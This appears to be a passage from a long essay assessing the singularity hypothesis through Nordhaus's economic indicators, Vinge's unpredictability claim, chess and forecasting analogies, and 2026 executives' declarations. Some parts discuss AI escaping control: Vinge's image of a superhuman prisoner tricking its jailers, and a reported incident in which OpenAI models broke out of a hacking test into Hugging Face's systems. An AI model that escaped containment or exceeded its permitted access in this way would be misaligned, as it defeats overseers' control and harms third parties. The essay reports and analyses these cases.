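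In practice the problem is worse, because forecasters do not know the starting rate and have to estimate it from the same data. An exponential that grows at about 14 per cent a year matches the hyperbola at the start and after five years, and stays within about 6 per cent of it in between. Few measurements of AI are that precise. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was more than ten times the bottom. Comparing growth rates instead of levels helps little, since each growth rate depends on two uncertain measurements. If every level has an independent error of 10 per cent, a growth rate calculated from two successive years has an error of about 14 percentage points. That is more than the gap in year five between an exponential growing at 10 per cent and the hyperbola, which by then is growing at 20 per cent.

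Shrinking doubling times are a clearer sign, but detecting them takes at least two doublings. The hyperbola doubles in five years and again in two and a half, so by the time an observer has measured both, three-quarters of the time before the blow-up has passed. A technology that starts out growing ten times as fast reaches the blow-up in one year. Because evidence from the curve arrives so late, there is a practical reason to test the causes instead.

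### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus does this for the economy as a whole. He first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. The results here come from the revised version, Nordhaus (2017). He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year, and looks for a mechanism that could bring it about.

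Whether rapid progress in computers makes economic growth accelerate depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, because people still need physical goods such as food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, cheaper computing matters less and less, and growth falls back towards that of the scarce inputs. If it is above 1, production shifts towards "information capital", such as computers and software, which produces more information capital, and growth keeps rising. In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. In the later stages the growth rate itself rises by roughly 10 per cent a year, so growth is faster than exponential but does not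 reach infinity at any finite date. This puts it in the intermediate class that Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Nordhaus considered the objection that superintelligent machines would only continue past trends. He replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas these machines would replace the intelligence that makes human labour unique. Cutting an airline's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot with a drone makes it infinite. People have so far stayed useful because innovation creates new tasks while machines take over old ones. If machines also did the automating, they could take over tasks faster than new ones are created. This is a causal reply to Tyler, who treats the last step in replacing human labour like any earlier step. Nordhaus admits that it is highly speculative.

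Nordhaus derived six indicators from the model and checked them against American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It uses 12 indicators and keeps three of Nordhaus's six. Its edition of 1 July 2026 reports "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The table compares the two exercises.

| Nordhaus's indicator | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
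|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Left out |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive: reaches 80 per cent around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: falling slowly | Left out |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive: more than 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence, on three measures |
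| Official figures hide rising productivity | Negative | Left out |

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise growth without causing a singularity. They were shifting slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

The Stanford group left out two of the indicators because they are hard to measure. It also left out the ratio of capital to output, because an indicator can test a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fixes its direction, and two reasonable models disagree about this one. Nordhaus's model implies that the ratio should rise as the singularity approaches, while the Stanford group expects it to fall eventually because each unit of capital would produce more and more.

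Stanford rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild, six as neutral and none as contradictory. The mild ones include real interest rates, which the June edition had rated neutral, and electricity generation. These ratings depend heavily on the method. For each indicator, the group estimates a trend from data up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level, and calculates how unusual the latest figures would be if nothing had changed since. A value in the top 5 per cent of the simulated range counts as strong evidence. Capital's share of income therefore earns that rating by continuing an old upward trend, even though it shows no sign of speeding up. Stanford chose this rule so that persistent trends would count, but a deflationary critic would treat the same observation as evidence against the hypothesis.

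A break in the growth figures would be the hardest to dispute, but they show none. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, did see early signs of one. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. It covers only one year, and the lab's July edition still finds no break in labour productivity. At 2.7 per cent, output per hour would double every 26 years instead of every 50, a large change for an economy but far below 20 per cent growth. Philip Trammell, an economist at the lab, wrote in its June edition that there was still little evidence of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

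Contributors to a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted most of Nordhaus's findings but questioned how much they show. One pointed out that Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions, compared with David Roodman's projection, which fits one curve, with random variation, to long-run economic growth. He thought that acceleration comes in phases, so the slow growth of recent decades might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years without ruling it out. He would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below a half based on this kind of economic evidence. He added that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

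A more serious limitation, for the question of self-improvement, is that Nordhaus's model assumes how fast information technology improves. The model covers the replacement of labour by information, but not whether better AI systems speed up the development of still better ones. If that happened at a few companies, it would show up in national statistics only after the resulting systems had spread through the economy. Nordhaus also placed the singularity around 2100 by extending the recent rise in capital's share of income in a straight line, which assumes that the causes of the rise will stay as strong as they were. His tests are evidence against an economic singularity already under way, but they provide little evidence about the software loop, for which the relevant measures are research effort, AI's share of it and the efficiency of training.

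### Which versions survive

The deflationary critique refutes the version of the hypothesis that relies on exponential growth alone. An exponential curve has no break, so anyone who wants one has to choose where to put it, as Kurzweil did with 2045. The critique also refutes the literal version, in which progress becomes infinite, and the version in which machines suddenly take over on the day they reach "human level", since they surpass people at different tasks in different decades.

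The version based on feedback does predict something the trends do not, because its claims could turn out false even if every present trend continued. It may still be wrong, and the measured feedback for software is too close to the threshold for confidence either way. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's review of the recent criticism, reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the most extreme take-offs as highly improbable, but regards as credible a short period of recursive self-improvement that changes what AI systems can do enough to matter for safety.

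Much of the critique is also still valid as a demand that supporters be specific. If someone forecasts a singularity without saying which quantity will speed up and under what conditions, no observation could count against the forecast, and a critic can fairly treat it as trend extrapolation with a dramatic name.

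## Is the future beyond superhuman machines unpredictable?

Three of the hypothesis's four claims are forecasts that observers can check as events unfold. The fourth is a claim about forecasting, that nobody today can foresee the world beyond the break. Vinge gave this claim its best-known form. The reasoning is roughly that people predict social events largely by working out what others will want and think of, which they can do because human minds are much alike. A machine far more intelligent than any human would have ideas that no human could have had. Once such ideas shape events, a forecaster's model fails because it leaves out the most important cause of those events.

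In 1993 Vinge returned to the trouble science fiction writers had with the far future. He wrote that they now faced an "opaque wall across the future", and that even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to lie beyond it.

He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better design. He thought the difference was profound because he doubted, as Walsh later did, that just running a dog's mind faster could bring it to the human level. His case for unpredictability depends mainly on the strong kind. People might be unable to keep up with a very fast human-like mind, but they would still understand what it wanted. He described strongly superhuman minds as able to copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. He doubted that ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging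 selves would apply to them.

Vinge's claim can be read strongly, to mean that nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman machines appear, or weakly, to mean that the usual forecasting methods become less reliable.

### Can nobody predict anything?

The strong reading is compatible with human extinction, a golden age and a world that hardly changes, so no event could contradict it. But it does imply that forecasters' predictions will do no better than chance. Someone could refute that by recording predictions now and comparing them with what happens, but only after the machines arrive.

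The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) pointed out in a mailing-list message that if the singularity is defined as the point beyond which prediction is meaningless, whether it happens depends on who is predicting. On that definition, it would not happen for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded.

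Vinge himself made many predictions about what would happen after superhuman machines appeared. In his 1993 paper, he forecast that the human era would end shortly afterward and that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail. To support the second forecast, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. The forecast is persuasive because readers know what a prisoner wants, but the strong reading rules out such knowledge about a superhuman machine.

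A defender can reply, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does, that we can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be, because we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions we cannot now conceive. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strong reading, since "the changes will be profound" is a prediction.

### Vinge's critics in 1998

To get the idea properly examined, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. A two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for technology enthusiasts.

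In his comment, Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not merely that we don't know. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. This strong claim is therefore incompatible with much of the case for AI safety. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, whereas a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

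Bostrom then offered some predictions of his own:

- A superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If many independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour.
- The values of the people who build the first superintelligence would largely determine what the world becomes, because it would have the power to make the world fit them.

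He developed the last of these into an argument he called the track hypothesis. Only a few sets of values are likely to be influential when the first superintelligence appears, and each has an end state that satisfies it best, so the future would settle into one of a small number of tracks. Bostrom accepted that people might be unable to calculate what an end state looks like or imagine living in it. For example, a forecaster could know that a machine will fill the universe with pleasure without knowing what physical arrangement produces the most pleasure.

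The track hypothesis assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine their values. In 1998 Bostrom treated failure as a serious mistake that might happen. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he spends several chapters on how hard it would be to avoid. If machines can end up with values that nobody chose, the number of tracks is no longer small, and a survey of influential people's values is of little use in predicting which one the world will take.

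Hanson also objected to Vinge's comparison of our inability to understand superhuman minds with a goldfish's inability to understand us. He denied that minds form a single scale on which each is unable to understand those far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and also have language and sciences of the mind, so someone could probably explain to them whatever new concepts a superhuman mind required. He noted that even very stupid computer programs can follow almost anything if somebody spells it out in enough detail. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

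Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong reading, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find views like Hanson's more plausible. He now imagined that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, with most of its thinking done by non-conscious processes.

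In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney made a further argument against the animal comparison. He suggested asking whether insects, which probably understand nothing, can predict people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from human habits. By analogy, people might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

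The insect example is less comforting than Finney suggests. A butterfly can dodge a hand, but its instincts don't prepare it for insecticide or a motorway through its meadow. It predicts humans well in the situations its ancestors met but fails in new ones, which can matter more to its survival. The example therefore counts against the strong reading but supports the weak one quite well.

### What remains of the claim

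Vinge finally reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson had few objections to the second claim and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the real disagreement was about timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become hard to imagine over the next billion years, while Vinge thought this would probably take a few years once superhuman machines existed.

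The claim of unpredictability seems strong largely because of that timing. Vinge's evidence for the timing was his comparison between natural selection, human thought and faster machine simulation. Hanson answered that economic progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and had hardly sped up over a century in which processors became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might so far have supplied too little thinking to matter. Vinge ranked a very fast transition first among the possibilities. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

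The weak reading, unlike the strong one, can be tested. If it is right, forecasts made with the usual methods should become less accurate as machines take over more decisions. But faster change alone would have the same effect, because if progress ran ten times as fast, a five-year forecast would have to cover fifty years of change at the old pace. A fair test would therefore compare forecasts over equal amounts of change instead of equal numbers of years. If accuracy still fell, that would be evidence that the new minds are harder to predict and not merely faster.

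### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky had accepted that nobody can predict a much stronger chess player's moves, and in *Belief in Intelligence* he explains what can be predicted instead. He would guess the same moves for Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases he can only pick the best move he sees. Yet he believes Kasparov is the better player. That belief is testable because it implies that the game will end in some winning position for Kasparov, so a draw or a loss would count against it.

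When one chess player is much stronger than the other, an onlooker can be almost sure who will win but has almost no chance of predicting every move. If draws are ignored, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has a 99 per cent chance of winning. If the stronger player makes forty moves and the onlooker has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each one, which would be very good, the chance of guessing all forty is about one in a trillion.

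The confidence that Kasparov will win comes from knowing that he is trying to win and is good at it, not just from finding his moves surprising. In the discussion of *expected creative surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader points out that a player who moves at random is also impossible to predict and reliably loses. The discussion also covers a computer that picks its moves at random using the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to each of Kasparov's possible moves. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the computer's moves are as hard for Yudkowsky to guess as Kasparov's, but it plays much worse because it sometimes makes terrible moves.

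Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport even though he cannot predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He does not even need to know where in the city the journey starts.

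Applying this reasoning to a superhuman machine requires knowing its goals, its abilities and who might oppose it. The rules of chess specify the goal, but nobody has written down the goals of a future machine, and a forecaster who gets them wrong will confidently predict the wrong outcome. Bostrom's prediction of expansion into space partly avoids this problem, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, but it still assumes that the machine has a goal for which more resources are always better.

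The rules of chess also limit what the stronger player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, but knows that it will not knock over the board. A superhuman machine acting in the world would have no such fixed list of moves. People could still predict that it would tend to achieve its goals, but the side effects would be much harder to predict.

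### The Age of Em

In 2016 Hanson applied his view in *The Age of Em*, a book that uses standard economics to forecast a society of machine minds. An "em" is an emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap and works out the consequences. Because anyone can copy a skilled em for the price of the hardware, competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running one. Employers copy the most productive minds, so most ems descend from at most about a thousand people. Ems typically run about a thousand times faster than humans and crowd into a few dense cities to avoid communication delays. The economy doubles about once a month, or about 4,000-fold growth in a year, and ordinary humans live off their investments.

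A forecast this detailed is hard to reconcile with the claim that we can say nothing about the future beyond such machines. It could be wrong in many specific ways, and readers can follow its reasoning and dispute any step.

The main objection is that Hanson makes the future predictable by giving its inhabitants, the ems, human motives and habits of thought. That makes them weak superhumans in Vinge's terms, and the book does not cover the minds Vinge's argument is about. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time and says much less about what follows. His starting assumption has also become less likely. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems trained on data already do much of the work at AI companies.

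Some of the economics does not depend on ems being human. If many owners compete to sell the labour of any minds that are cheap to copy, the price of that labour should fall towards the cost of copying. The price need not fall if one machine or company controls all the minds, a possibility Bostrom had already allowed for in his comment on economic behaviour.

### Before farming and industry

Hanson's monthly doubling time fits a pattern in very long-run growth. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that history seems to consist of a few growth modes, each much faster than the last, but he puts little weight on this pattern as evidence that another will follow. By Hanson's rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.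 Growth sped up about 250 times in the first change and about 67 times in the second. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This extrapolation rests on only two cases and does not predict how people would live.

People who lived before farming or industry were no better able to predict what would follow. Foragers left no record of what they expected, but they had no experience of states, taxes or writing from which to imagine them, and farming spread too slowly for any one person to see where it led. By the time of industrialisation, there were written forecasts. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, which was a fair description of much of the farming era. British output then outgrew population for two centuries, so forecasters had to discard a good model even though no superhuman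 mind had appeared.

Other expectations from that period were more accurate. In a letter of 1780, Benjamin Franklin hoped that agriculture would need less labour and double its produce, and that medicine would prevent or cure every disease. He overestimated medicine, but he was right about the direction in both cases. People had always wanted more food, less toil and longer lives, so, as with the drive to the airport, he could predict part of the outcome from their goals without knowing which discoveries would help achieve them.

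Vinge thought the coming change would differ from earlier ones, which people could adapt to with the minds they already had. Franklin did not foresee the tractor, but someone could have explained it to him in an afternoon. Vinge compared the change he expected to the difference between a four-celled embryo and a child. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email debate, doubted that such a gap in understanding was new. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and thought that companies already act as minds larger than any of their members. His 747 example shows that people can rely on things they do not understand, since passengers can predict where the plane will land without knowing how it works. But their prediction depends on the people who built and fly the plane sharing their goals, and nobody can yet say that a superhuman machine would share the goals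 of the people relying on it.

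## Is "singularity" the right word?

Vinge chose the word "singularity" to express this loss of foresight. He borrowed it from mathematics and physics, where it has fairly exact meanings. Critics object that the arrival of superhuman machines fits neither meaning.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity. A simple example is 1/*x* at *x* = 0. The function equals 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, but it has no value at *x* = 0. The curve is regular everywhere else, even where it is steep near zero, so the only singularity is the point at zero itself.

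The best-known singularity in physics lies at the centre of a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that matter there reaches infinite density. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory stops working at that point, and expect a better theory to give a finite answer.

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from within which nothing can return, not even light, so someone outside can never receive news from inside. For the black hole in the middle of our galaxy, the horizon is about 12 million kilometres from the centre. In 1983 Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds to the centre of a black hole, but his idea of a line that nobody can see past fits the horizon. Only his remark that our models must be discarded fits the centre, where general relativity fails.

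Even the event horizon is an imperfect comparison. It hides what happens inside, but general relativity still applies there, so physicists can calculate what would happen to a person who fell through. Hanson similarly thinks that ordinary theories would still apply to a world of superhuman machines.

### Curves with and without a singular point

Many forecasts of the singularity rely on exponential growth, which has no singular point. Walsh contrasts two functions of time, 1/(1 − *t*) and 2^*t*, which both equal 1 at *t* = 0. At *t* = 0.99 the first is 100 and the second is just under 2. At *t* = 1 the first has no value, while the second equals 2 and keeps rising, with a finite slope at every date. Walsh calls this objection a quibble and moves on to other arguments.

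The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that an ordinary bank account also grows exponentially, so computers are remarkable for the speed of their growth, which he put at 60 per cent a year, and not for its shape. He saw no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time.

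The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post. World population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, so its long-run growth was faster than exponential. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether there was room to reach 10 or even 100 per cent a year before technology hit its limits. He thought most people would call a rise of that size a singularity.

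Christiano is right about the history, but in defending the word he gives up its mathematical meaning. A quantity growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years, and one growing at 100 per cent doubles in one year. These are enormous changes for an economy, but neither involves a point where anything becomes infinite.

When a formula does go to infinity, it has usually stopped describing the world, as von Foerster's population curve did. Such formulas are easy to produce. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to its next leading model and 73 days to the one after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next 49 days. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days in 2026. Companies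 also choose version numbers partly for marketing.

A defender of the word can accept all this and reply that physicists also use "singularity" for a point where the formulas stop working. Such a point may deserve a name, but it may appear in one description of a thing and not in another. In the first exact description of a black hole, published in 1916, a term went to infinity at the event horizon as well as at the centre. Physicists took decades to agree that the infinity at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates and vanishes in better ones. Hutter's chess score went to infinity for a similar reason, because he had chosen a scale on which perfect play has no finite value. Anyone who derives a singularity from a curve should therefore check that it is still there after a change of scale.

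### Many claims under one name

Yudkowsky's three schools were already using the word for conflicting claims by 2007, and journalists have since added more meanings. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological development. The business leaders in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) see it as a turning point when AI drives change too fast for people to keep up. An AI system that slowly improved itself under close supervision would meet only the first description.

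"Singularity" is a broad term, but it can still be useful as a name for the combination of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, which Eden found in all careful accounts. The ambiguity does more harm when someone announces that the singularity has happened, because listeners have to guess which claim to check.

The phrase "the singularity" also suggests a single event. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, doubts that our descendants will ever pick out one such moment. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced much further on some than on others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, make a similar point in remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. They say there is "no single ladder"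 for people and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a date on which machines overtake people in general. It is weaker against Chalmers's argument, which requires a machine to cross a threshold in only one ability, such as programming, even if it still cannot tie a shoelace.

Bostrom also defends the word by comparing the change to a fall into a black hole. In remarks to Business Insider, quoted by The Week, he said that whoever glides over the event horizon is cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, yet everything still seems the same as before. Physics supports this for large black holes, because the forces that stretch a falling body are weaker at the horizon of a larger one. A person falling into the one at the centre of our galaxy would feel nothing special on crossing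 the horizon, and would reach the black hole's centre within about a minute. A boundary can therefore be sharp and decisive even if the people who cross it experience only gradual change.

But physicists can calculate where a horizon lies from the mass and spin of the black hole, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. The comparison also requires something to become impossible at the boundary. Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's horizon, and the natural equivalent for AI is that people can no longer stop or reverse the process. Someone who says we may already have crossed the line without noticing should say which option we have lost. Marcus thinks people can still switch the systems off and fail to do so mainly out of greed.

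Critics also mock the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the age. Kurzweil invites the comparison because he gives the singularity a date and predicts that it will transform humanity and may let people live indefinitely. Walsh regrets the idea's association with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. He thinks this association has distracted researchers from the more basic question of whether machines can rapidly increase their own intelligence.

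The name's religious overtones are not evidence against the hypothesis. Good's argument includes no promise of salvation, and its premises could be true even if some people believe them for bad reasons. But a name that makes the idea sound like a creed gives sceptics an excuse not to examine those premises, which is a fair reason to prefer a different name.

### The declarations of 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which opened with the claim that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. But he argued that the change would be gradual and that people would come to treat each new ability as routine (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He also wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which, Shivam notes, he distinguished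 from an AI system that updates its own code entirely by itself. Altman thus uses "singularity" to mean a long transition that begins while people are still in charge.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more cautious. On 20 May 2026 he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and he described the recent progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He placed the singularity itself in the future, so critics who say it has not arrived are not contradicting him.

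Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 22 July Elon Musk replied to a post about this and other advances, "We are in the Singularity", without defining the term. Altman said much the same on a podcast released three days later. According to ABC News, he called it the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and said he had been waiting for it all his life.

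Altman probably did not mean that superintelligence already existed. In November he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather not build it than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). That promise makes sense only if they think nobody has built it yet. His podcast remark seems to be a short and rather careless version of his essay.

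Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun, and mentioned AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, drugs in clinical trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

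Clark's definition requires acceleration, but it does not require a machine that beats people at everything or a successor that machines design alone. In a panel discussion the day before, he had mentioned "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job", as quoted in KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). He was complaining that his children's toys are more tightly regulated, so the phrase may have been partly a joke. The case he made in the lecture does not depend on that phrase or on people having lost control, although a Reuters story carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control.

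Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models but also relied on a model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9 per cent a year over four years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than half of the 20 per cent that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity. A finance ministry could plan for it with the methods it already has.

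On 22 November Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived too. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported on it. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. A correct proof would show that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but it would not refute LeCun's point, because his examples concern the physical world.

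### What the critics replied

Marcus complained in the summer that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity". The complaint was fair when applied to Musk and to Altman's podcast remark. Clark gave a definition in October that current AI systems could plausibly meet.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed his own statement. Russell pointed out, in comments reported by Shivam, that Altman had recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply if the singularity means machines improving themselves without people, but it is weaker against the slow transition in Altman's essay, in which reaching that point would be one stage among many.

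Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He compared an AI system to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom every day is the first day at work. He was therefore more cautious about current AI than his black hole comparison might suggest.

Much of the disagreement concerned the Hugging Face attack. James Barrat, who has written books about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and said the breach showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Riemer and Peter saw it as a gross security failure at OpenAI, and said people mistook it for an awakening because the systems talk like us. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would require both a loss of control and an AI that set its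 own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The breach shows that a company can lose control of its models for a time, which is serious, but it doesn't show that the company can't regain control.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". In March he had said that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas, had effectively arrived. These statements are consistent, since a machine could match people at most tasks without setting off runaway improvement.

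### The older definitions applied to 2026

Several definitions were on record long before these declarations, so they could not have been written to fit the systems of 2026. The table also includes Clark's definition for comparison.

| Definition | Met by the end of 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam: human affairs as we know them cannot continue | No | People still work, trade and govern in familiar ways |
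| Good: a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | No | By Marcus's count in the summer, AI could do at most two of ten tests of expert ability |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence drives progress | No | AI speeds up research, but people direct it |
| Vinge: our models must be discarded | No | Trend lines still give usable forecasts, though often too cautious ones |
| Yudkowsky: each improvement triggers more than one other | Not shown | Cunningham and colleagues judged the loop too weak so far |
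| Kurzweil: technology irreversibly transforms human life | Cannot be settled | The definition names no quantity or threshold |
| Nordhaus: economic growth above 20 per cent a year | No | Productivity figures show no clear break |
| Clark: science speeds up until people struggle to keep up | In part | Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but public records show a sharp acceleration only in finding software flaws |

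Kurzweil's definition is the hardest to apply. Tyler thinks technology has already met it, but nearly any answer to whether it has is defensible. Kurzweil could have made the definition more precise by specifying a rate of economic growth, but FAI's *kurzweilomics revisited* notes that he was reluctant to do so in *The Singularity Is Near*, although he had offered a quantitative theory in his 2001 essay. His forecast that people will merge with machines is clearer, and it has not come true.

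Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is so strict that the absence of one is limited reassurance. A machine fails to meet it if people remain better at a single intellectual activity, even if machines do almost everything else. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem and closed 97 per cent of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents were far from ultraintelligent. But a company could still change the pace of its research a great deal with systems like these. People who wait for a machine that meets Good's definition before paying attention might therefore learn of an acceleration very late.

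### More specific names

Tyler and the 2023 trilemma paper both recommend dropping the word. There are at least four possible replacements, which differ in meaning.

The term "intelligence explosion" implies runaway improvement in machine design, but not that anything becomes infinite or that nobody can foresee the outcome. Good gave no rate, so writers who use the term still need to say how fast the explosion would be.

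"Recursive self-improvement" names only the process, which could slow down with each generation. In practice the process has many degrees, as Altman's "larval" and Bostrom's "first stirrings" suggest, though Shivam thinks observers can check for it because a system either is improving its own successor or isn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a stricter definition of "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor builds the next one in the same way. According to Portfolio, he wrote in late November that this did not yet exist but could in the near future.

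"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from about the human level to far above it, so the term draws attention to speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff economically, as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would still be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen, and could be faster than a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's. "Slow takeoff" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the scale.

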